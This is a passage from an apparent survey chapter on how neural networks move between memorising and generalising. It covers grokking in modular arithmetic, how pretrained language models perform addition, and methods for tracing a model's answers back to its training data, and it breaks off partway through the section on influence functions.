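Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to look for them throughout training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it falls as the algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should survive this, because memorisation spreads over all the frequencies, so excluded loss rises when the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

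For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss because the network was memorising. From then until epoch 9,400, training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually relied more on the algorithm for the training pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, while the network removed the memorised solution, which had been adding wrong answers to the output on unseen pairs.

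Anyone relying on test accuracy alone would therefore date the algorithm thousands of epochs too late. However, the measures require a complete explanation of the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that researchers typically derive such measures from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when a network would generalise.

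### The whole table would have fitted

The network appears to have had enough room for the whole table, so a lack of space would not explain why it switched. Each of the 12,769 answers is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, storing it would take about 24,000 parameters. The network's listed dimensions imply about 227,000, more than nine times as many.

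The network also had to memorise only its training set, which was 30 per cent of the pairs. This came to about 26,000 bits, which would fit in some 7,300 parameters. Even at the lower rate of 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye found in small transformers, the training set would need about 33,000 parameters and the full table about 111,000. The network memorised its training set before it generalised, so something other than lack of room must have made it generalise.

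### Why the network gives up the table

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Even after the network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its ordinary loss by giving the right answers higher probability, which usually takes larger parameters. Training settles where the growth driven by the loss balances the shrinking from weight decay.

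Suppose the network contains two circuits (sets of connections) that each produce the answer, one by recalling memorised training pairs and the other by trigonometry. If the trigonometric circuit can reach the same confidence with smaller parameters, training lowers the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. For grokking to occur, the trigonometric circuit must also be slower to learn, because otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

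The amount of training data affects which circuit can reach a given confidence with smaller parameters. Every new training pair adds to what the memorising circuit must store, while the trigonometric circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric circuit. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters for the same confidence, while the others did not. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size*, below which the memorising circuit needs smaller parameters and above which the trigonometric circuit does.

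This theory predicts that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of the same data. Varma and colleagues took networks with perfect test accuracy, continued training them on a smaller part of the training set, and found that accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. They call this *ungrokking*. The smaller set contained no new examples, so the networks cannot have lost the algorithm by learning new material. Accuracy fell at about the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay penalises the memorising and generalising circuits alike.

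Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. But the critical size depended on a network's training history. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70 per cent test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

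The biggest gap in the explanation is that grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions). Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself weakly favours simpler solutions, which would explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay. Too much weight decay is also harmful. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks adding modulo 97 generalised only within a narrow range of weight-decay settings.

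This account complements Song and Ye's, because learning speed helps explain which solution training reaches first and weight decay helps explain which one lasts.

### The clock and the pizza

Architecture can change which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Ordinary one-layer transformers mostly used the rotation method described above, which the paper calls the clock. When the researchers fixed the attention to give every token equal weight, the network still placed the numbers on circles but added them with a different algorithm.

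The second method, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 6 + 10 all equal 4, and their midpoints lie on the line that joins 2 to 8 through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and these lines mark out pairs of opposite slices. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The networks reduced these errors by using several circles with different spacings. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

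The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from fixed to normal and found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as it increased. In wider networks the switch happened at a higher attention strength, probably because extra width adds more to the feed-forward part than to attention.

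Both kinds of network scored 100 per cent on unseen pairs, so test accuracy did not distinguish them. Many other successful networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the rest used lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

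The clock and the pizza are more alike when described more abstractly. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responded to answers spaced about four apart. Such a group narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and groups with different spacings together identify the answer.

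Depth matters too, though not in a simple way. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that plain four-layer feed-forward networks failed to generalise, while eight-layer ones with residual connections (which add each layer's input back to its output) succeeded. Such findings need many runs to be trustworthy. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of a model with 12,000 parameters, single runs suggested three results, including that training on a graphics processor suppresses grokking, but all three disappeared in repeat runs from different random starting points.

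### From sums to facts

Language models mostly handle facts, which can also be combined by rule. If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts about invented entities and some of the two-step facts that follow from them. With 2,000 entities and 7.2 times as many two-step facts as single facts, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but got at most 9.2 per cent of the unseen two-step facts right. It approached 100 per cent after about 50 times as many training steps.

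The ratio of two-step to single facts determined how long this took. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no real difference, and larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved similarly. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the make-up of the data is critical, not its size.

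Their explanation is similar to that of Varma and colleagues. A network that memorises everything at a ratio of 7.2 must store 8.2 facts for each single fact. One that has learned the rule stores each single fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for the first step and once in the upper layers for the second. Adding entities increases the storage both networks need in proportion, but raising the ratio adds much only to what the memorising network must store.

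The rule the network learned still depended on which facts it could look up. Accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million training steps, on two-step facts built from single facts that had appeared in training only on their own. The upper layers had no copy of those single facts, because nothing in training had required one. On a different task, comparing two entities, the networks did extend the rule to such facts.

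*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes that grokking creates the reasoning procedure. In its experiments, networks followed the same internal paths whether or not they had grokked, and the long training only connected more memorised facts to those paths. Transfer to new facts was limited. With enough two-step examples, stopping early gave equally good results, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues saw at high ratios.

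### Grokking in pretraining

Grokking should be rarer in pretraining than in these experiments. A large language model sees most of its text about once, so it has little chance to fit a small training set and then train on it for a thousand times longer. It also sees many examples of any common rule, and plentiful data removed the delay before generalisation in the modular tasks. Varma and colleagues' explanation also requires a wide gap between a quickly learned, inefficient circuit and a slowly learned, efficient one. They expect a language model to contain many circuits with a range of learning speeds and efficiencies, which would make any jump in test accuracy more gradual.

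Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, go further and call grokking an edge case with little bearing on practical training. They point out that, outside arithmetic, researchers have mostly produced it by starting the network with parameters much larger than usual. *Omnigrok* (2022), which reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, describes its set-up as slightly non-standard and the effect as relatively weak. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think such edge cases are useful for testing general theories, and cite the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues as an example.

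Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the most direct claim to have found grokking in a real pretraining run, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. The loss on different groups of training passages levelled off at different times, and performance on related test questions rose later, with no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise. Mathematics and code required many more such passages than common-sense questions did. Meanwhile, different passages came to use more similar routes through the blocks, which Li and colleagues read as a sign of shared computation.

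However, the evidence for a switch from lookup to algorithm is weak. Li and colleagues count a passage as memorised once its loss is low and stable, but they acknowledge that this can happen before the model has trained on the passage, in which case the low loss reflects general skill. They also group test questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, so a rise at about that time is partly a result of the grouping.

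Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining. They trained models with 35 million to 130 million parameters on web text and, without fine-tuning them, tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered ones, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They then separated the examples whose key phrase (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") occurred in the training text from those whose phrase did not.

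For five types of grammar, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80 per cent accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on phrases that occurred in the text than on other phrases. Random divisions of the examples did not reproduce this lag. But the five came from 67 candidate datasets, most of which the models learned too early or too late to be useful, and a sixth eligible dataset showed no lag. Phrases that occur in the text may contain words that are more common, which would make them easier whether or not the model had stored the phrases. The lag is also small compared with the thousandfold delay in modular division.

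Other studies suggest that storing and generalising overlap. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that the Pythia models did much of their memorising while they were learning basic grammar, or even earlier. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) describes a clearer delay in the ability to copy from earlier text. Training loss had stabilised after 5 billion tokens, but development continued in the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

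Language models can also revert to memorised patterns during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested successive checkpoints of the OLMo 3 and Apertus models on tasks where memorised patterns conflict with information in the prompt. One test flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt, so a model had to follow the examples and ignore the labels' usual meaning. The checkpoints switched back and forth between relying on memorised patterns and using the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Varma and colleagues had to reduce the training data to make a modular-addition network revert, but OLMo 3's training data was still growing, so its reversals probably have a different cause.

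## Ordinary arithmetic in pretrained language models

The modular-addition networks trained only on one table, whereas a pretrained language model learns ordinary addition from whatever sums, price lists and dates occur in its text. It has more than enough parameters to memorise the short sums. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 60,600 bits in the table of two-digit sums would take about 17,000 parameters, and GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has 6 billion. But *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the model got only 80.5 per cent right. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of similar size, got 98 per cent.

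GPT-J's mistakes suggest that it was not looking up answers in a table. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and another 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. There is no reason to expect errors in a table to mostly leave the last digit right. Three teams have looked inside pretrained models to find out how they do arithmetic, and they describe the process in quite different terms.

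### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The problems covered all four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, each a single token. To see which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, the equals sign. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer there.

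About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for most of the layer's contribution to the answer. (A neuron here is one of the key-value cells that Geva and colleagues described.) Many of them responded to a narrow, recognisable pattern. One fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores for numbers in that range. Others responded to results with a 6 in the tens place, or to a number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. For 226 − 68, several such neurons fire and each adds a little to the score for 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

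They tested the idea by silencing all the neurons of one heuristic type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on other problems. They also took each problem separately and silenced the neurons whose heuristics applied to it. In Pythia, silencing 25 of these neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, while silencing random heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

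In the paper, the correct answer retained 96 per cent of its score when the researchers kept only a few attention heads and all the feed-forward layers. This shows that most attention heads are unnecessary, but not what the feed-forward layers do. The researchers also found that 91 per cent of important neurons matched at least one heuristic. Their matching rule was fairly loose, requiring only a 60 per cent overlap between the problems that fitted the heuristic and the problems that activated the neuron most. Either figure could easily be misread as the share of arithmetic that heuristics explain.

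The account also explains errors poorly. On average, Llama 3 8B had more applicable heuristic neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was only slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues found no evidence that Pythia switched from an earlier method, as models trained on modular addition do. Its heuristics accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and they already produced most of its correct answers at step 23,000. Before then, Pythia was too poor at arithmetic to test, so the study could have missed an early stage in which it memorised a few common sums.

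### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way a model represents numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that a combination of nine quantities gives a good approximation to the vector for a number a:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. The first quantity places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them around a circle that repeats every T numbers, which combines with the line to form a helix.

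The proposed method of addition is the clock algorithm from modular addition, run on several circles at once. For 47 + 38, 47 is at 252 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 38 is at 288. These add up to 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees, which add up to 306, the position of 85. The number 185 has the same position as 85 on both circles, so the linear part would have to rule it out.

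To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for the right one. At the most responsive layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, which is 86 per cent of the 8.34 gained by inserting the model's own vector for the right number. A general-purpose summary of the vector with the same number of dimensions raised the score by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula does not fit just any data.

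In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of about 4,600 important neurons as a sum of waves in a, b and a + b. The model performed roughly 75 per cent as well with these formulas as with the same neurons' real inputs.

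The central step is also unexplained, which is a bigger gap than the missing quarter. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one, though they suspect the layers use the trigonometric identities that appear in modular addition. The helix for the sum also accounts for less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its feed-forward layers, unlike those of the other two, multiply two signals together, which may allow other methods.

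The helix helps explain GPT-J's errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace them to the final step, where the scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers that are off by exactly 10 also score highly. If the model were missing carries, answers that are 10 too low would be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but they found no such link.

Representing numbers on circles may be useful because it tolerates imprecision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers (R² = 0.997). But adding by position along that line gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself scored above 80 per cent.

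### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that contained 30 million features. They hoped that most of these features would each respond to one recognisable thing, and they traced which features led to an answer.

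For 36 + 59, the researchers found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to one for "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit, with "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five is enough to pick out 95. Neither path carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method, with the carry.

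The last-digit path includes a lookup table, with features that respond to particular pairs of digits such as 6 and 9. The network has to recognise these narrower cases first because a unit that adds one contribution from each number and fires above a threshold cannot fire for every sum equal to 5 and no others. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions.

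When Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. The digit-pair feature was also active where no sum was written. In a list of academic references, for example, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, because the year before the first volume was 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of a reusable procedure, since a table of memorised sums would not obviously be useful in a bibliography. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also reuses base-10 addition, applying it to cyclic concepts.

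Lindsey and colleagues do not report how much of Haiku's addition these two paths explain. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They say that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The experiments show that both paths exist and affect the answer, but other paths could matter just as much.

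### How far the three accounts conflict

The three accounts largely describe one mechanism at different levels. For example, a neuron's input might be a wave in a + b that peaks at every sum ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron reads the period-10 circle of the helix. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for results that end in 5, and it does the same job as the "sum ends in 5" feature in Haiku. A neuron whose input is a slower wave fires over a range of sums, like the one for results between 150 and 180. The first two teams both studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B.

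Many crude rules can also combine into an exact algorithm. In the toy networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each neuron's contribution to the answer is biased, but the biases cancel when the contributions are added, so the result is always right.

Researchers still disagree about how organised the process is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe stages that share an intermediate result, the helix for the sum. For addition in GPT-J, the evidence favours the stages. At some layers, the nine-dimensional helix for the sum captured what mattered in the last token's activity better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. Nikankin and colleagues showed which neurons matter, but those neurons could all be using the same helix as input. Their account does cover more of arithmetic,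 though. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, and a neuron that fires when both numbers are equal doesn't obviously fit the helix account.

None of the three accounts fully establishes how much of the process is lookup. Every number in the first two studies was a single token with its own stored vector, so the researchers could not test a model on a number absent from its training data, and the training text may well have included many of the sums. The internal evidence suggests that the models combine many smaller lookups, of number vectors and digit pairs, through something closer to a procedure, rather than looking up whole sums in a table. That may be why weight edits that stop a model from reciting memorized text also damage its arithmetic.

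### What pretraining contributes

A network can learn much of what it needs for addition from text that has little to do with arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. They then removed either the low-frequency Fourier features, which indicate rough size, or the high-frequency ones, which indicate remainders such as the last digit.

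| Waves removed | From feed-forward layers | From attention layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (rough size) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast (remainders) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The percentages are the accuracy that remained. The model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 without slow waves in the feed-forward layers, and by less than 6 without fast waves in attention. These errors match the two paths in Haiku, but attention plays a larger part in the arithmetic here than Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. Fine-tuning may account for some of the difference.

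The same network learned a cruder method when it trained on the sums from random starting parameters. It reached 94.4 per cent, developed no fast waves, and was often off by one. The effect was larger in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and reached only 54 per cent from a random start. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the number vectors from a pretrained model and left everything else random, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs. The architecture, parameter count and addition problems were the same, so the better content stored in these vectors, which the network looks up at its first step, let the later layers learn a more exact procedure.

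Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, investigated which properties of text produce these vectors. They found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. A visible wave is therefore poor evidence of a useful representation. As a stricter test, they checked whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector. A 300-million-parameter transformer trained on 10 billion tokens of web text scored 85.4, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

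Fu and colleagues then retrained the model on altered versions of the text. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before, the waves remained but the score fell to chance. Swapping the numbers of one passage with those of another reduced the score to 28.8. It was 45 when they allowed only one number in each training sequence, and 77.2 when they allowed eight. The useful structure therefore comes from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. This structure also helped with arithmetic later, since the model trained on unaltered text learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the one trained on text with random numbers.

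These results complicate an older argument for memorisation. Razeghi and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models calculate better with numbers that are common in their training text, and *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) cites this as a sign of overfitting and memorisation. Memorised sums would produce that pattern, but so could a model that applies the same procedure to every number, if it learned better vectors for common numbers because they appear in more varied contexts.

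Architecture affects the vectors too. Two recent recurrent networks, which process text in sequence without standard attention, scored nearly as well as the transformer on the last-digit test. An LSTM trained on the same text stayed at chance, although its waves were stronger than the transformer's. Adding residual connections to the LSTM largely fixed the problem.

### Splitting numbers into tokens

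How a model splits numbers into tokens changes the problem it has to solve. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone, with up to three digits per token. With numbers of up to nine digits, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry. The network therefore has to do a form of modular addition, and its number vectors developed clear periodic structure with both training methods tested.

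When every number and every answer fitted into one token, the network did not have to work with remainders. There were only about 500,000 different problems, and the network saw each about 1,000 times. What it learned depended on the training method and the random starting point. With one method, one run grokked and another never generalised.

Tokens of a single digit bring the task closer to school addition, as Nikankin and colleagues noted when they warned that their findings might not carry over to such models. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a case of this kind, with Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Wen and colleagues found that its activity varies smoothly with a quantity they call the carry potential:

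Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1.

The school method passes on an exact carry, but Qwen3-4B appears to estimate Φ with some error and then round down. If Φ is 1.98, a small error can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes clustered near such thresholds. GPT-J, which handles a two-digit number as one token, tends to miss by ten instead, because it also gives high scores to answers ten above and ten below the right one. The evidence for Qwen3-4B comes mainly from probes and maps of its last layer, so it shows what information is present better than it shows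 how the model computes it. Wen and colleagues used those readings to correct some of the wrong answers, which confirms that the right information was often there.

### Model size

Larger models seem to add in much the same way as smaller ones. Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect periodic structure, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results for Llama 3 8B and 70B, which both scored 97 per cent on addition. GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B are close in size to the smaller Llama but scored only 23 and 30 per cent on the same problems. Training data and design evidently mattered more here than a ninefold difference in parameters.

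These comparisons do not measure how the balance between heuristics and a shared procedure changes with size. Measuring that would require running the same internal tests on models of different sizes with the same data and architecture. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

### Addition in base 9

Changing the base separates the general method of addition from habits specific to base 10. In base 9, 7 + 8 is one nine and six units, so 47 + 38 is 86. Someone who knows the column method only has to carry at nine instead of ten, but a rule such as "7 and 8 give a last digit of 5" becomes wrong.

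*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this idea to two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. It also asked models to count in each base, to check that they understood the instructions. The paper tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with altered rules, including addition. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer to the altered tasks.

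Evidence from inside the models suggests why base 9 would be hard to do in one step. The last digit of a sum in base 9 is its remainder after division by 9, and Fu and colleagues found that remainders for 3, 7 and 9 could barely be read from number vectors learned from ordinary text. This reflects the data rather than a limit of transformers, because when the team trained networks on addition in base 15, the vectors came to encode remainders for 3, 5 and 15.

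The 2023 result is out of date as a measure of what language models can do. Two-digit addition in base 9 takes only a few written steps, so a current model that works through the problem in text before answering should have little trouble with it. The test is still useful for models that must answer immediately, because a drop in their accuracy from base 10 to base 9 roughly measures how much their addition depends on base-10 rules.

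## Tracing a model's answers to its training data

If a model answers a question by lookup, its training text should contain the answer, and it should not have learned the answer without that text. If it uses a procedure, the documents it learned from may never mention that particular answer. Finding out which training documents an answer depends on can therefore tell researchers something about the mix without examining the network's internals. They can search the training corpus for the answer's words and count how often they occur, or use influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if training had given a document more or less weight. Both methods require access to the training data, so outsiders can apply them to only a few models.

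### Word-for-word matches

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that compares a model's answer with trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. It uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that starts there, so that a program can find any phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Starting from each word of the answer, the system finds the longest stretch that also occurs in the corpus, then discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an answer about the singer Celine Dion, whose matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". A model could produce this phrase by recalling a memorised biography or by putting separate facts into a common sentence pattern.

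Exact matching misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

A lack of matches is therefore weak evidence against lookup. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions overlapped little with its training text, and mostly in the reasoning rather than the final judgement. The paper treats this as evidence against the model reproducing memorised moral decisions. But a judgement can be very short, and the model could have memorised it in different wording.

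### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even an exact copy of a training passage need not come from storage. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied passages that the Pythia models could reproduce, meaning that a model given 32 tokens continued with exactly the next 32. They sorted these passages into three groups:

- *Recitation* covers passages with at least six copies in the corpus, such as software licences and Bible verses.
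- *Reconstruction* covers passages that repeat or count upwards, such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned the pattern could write these without having seen them.
- *Recollection* covers everything else, which is mostly rare text with no simple pattern.

Reconstruction is closer to algorithmic computation than to lookup, although a simple test for memorisation would count it as a stored copy.

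Larger models reproduced more passages of every kind, and most were always recitation. But recollection grew fastest, from 4.49 per cent of reproduced passages at 70 million parameters to 11.34 per cent at 12 billion. This fits the idea that extra capacity lets a model store passages with fewer copies in the training data. Reconstruction barely increased, so the smallest models could already continue simple patterns almost as well as the largest.

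Recollection also grew the most during the training of the 12-billion-parameter model, while recitation's share fell. Repeated exposure to common passages therefore cannot explain all the later memorisation. Reconstruction increased suddenly after about 86 per cent of training. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned more complex patterns, but they did not test this.

Unusual prompts made recollection more likely, perhaps because each had appeared before only one continuation in the training data and so identified it uniquely. They had no such effect on reconstruction, which is expected if the model was following a pattern.

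However, the recollection figures probably include some text that the models did not store whole. The filter recognised only two kinds of pattern, and much of the recollected code followed other patterns. Much of the recollected prose was legal or religious, and Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised small differences between versions of common texts.

### Counting facts in the corpus

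Most answers do not reproduce a whole passage, so Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used a looser kind of match. They paired phrases from questions with phrases of similar meaning from the correct answers, and searched the training corpus for documents that contained both. For each pair they calculated

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both phrases) / C(question phrase)

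where C counts occurrences in the corpus. They then measured the rank correlation between these values and the probabilities that a language model gave to the same answer phrases. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the phrases exactly as the corpus counts did.

The main tests used Pythia models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. In translation, there was no significant correlation, and larger models produced more pairs of phrases that never occurred together in a training document. School mathematics problems also showed no significant correlation, either in Pythia or in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. On the knowledge questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the correlation exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew.

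These results are good evidence that factual answers depend more on specific associations in the corpus, but weaker evidence about what the models do on the other tasks. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the mathematics problems, so there was little successful reasoning to explain. Wang and colleagues also define generalisation as the opposite of this correlation, so a low value counts as generalisation whatever mechanism produced it. In the larger models, performance on all four tasks tended to improve with the number of related phrase pairs in the corpus. Either better memory or a procedure that improves with more examples would explain that.

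*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such associations cause a model to learn a fact by repeating short stretches of the early training of OLMo 2 1B and 7B with altered documents. The study focused on facts that the models had originally learned during those stretches. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the facts, but accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either part stopped the learning completely, but required replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents.

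The models may have learned part of each fact earlier in training, or pieced it together from documents that mentioned only one of the names. Similarly, in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still recalled many facts in Persian after the researchers deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object. Counting sentences that contain both names therefore misses some of the text a model learns a fact from.

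### How influence functions work

Counting requires researchers to decide in advance which words matter, whereas influence functions can rank any document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The direct experiment would be to retrain the model with one document added or removed, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model:

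influence of document z on an answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

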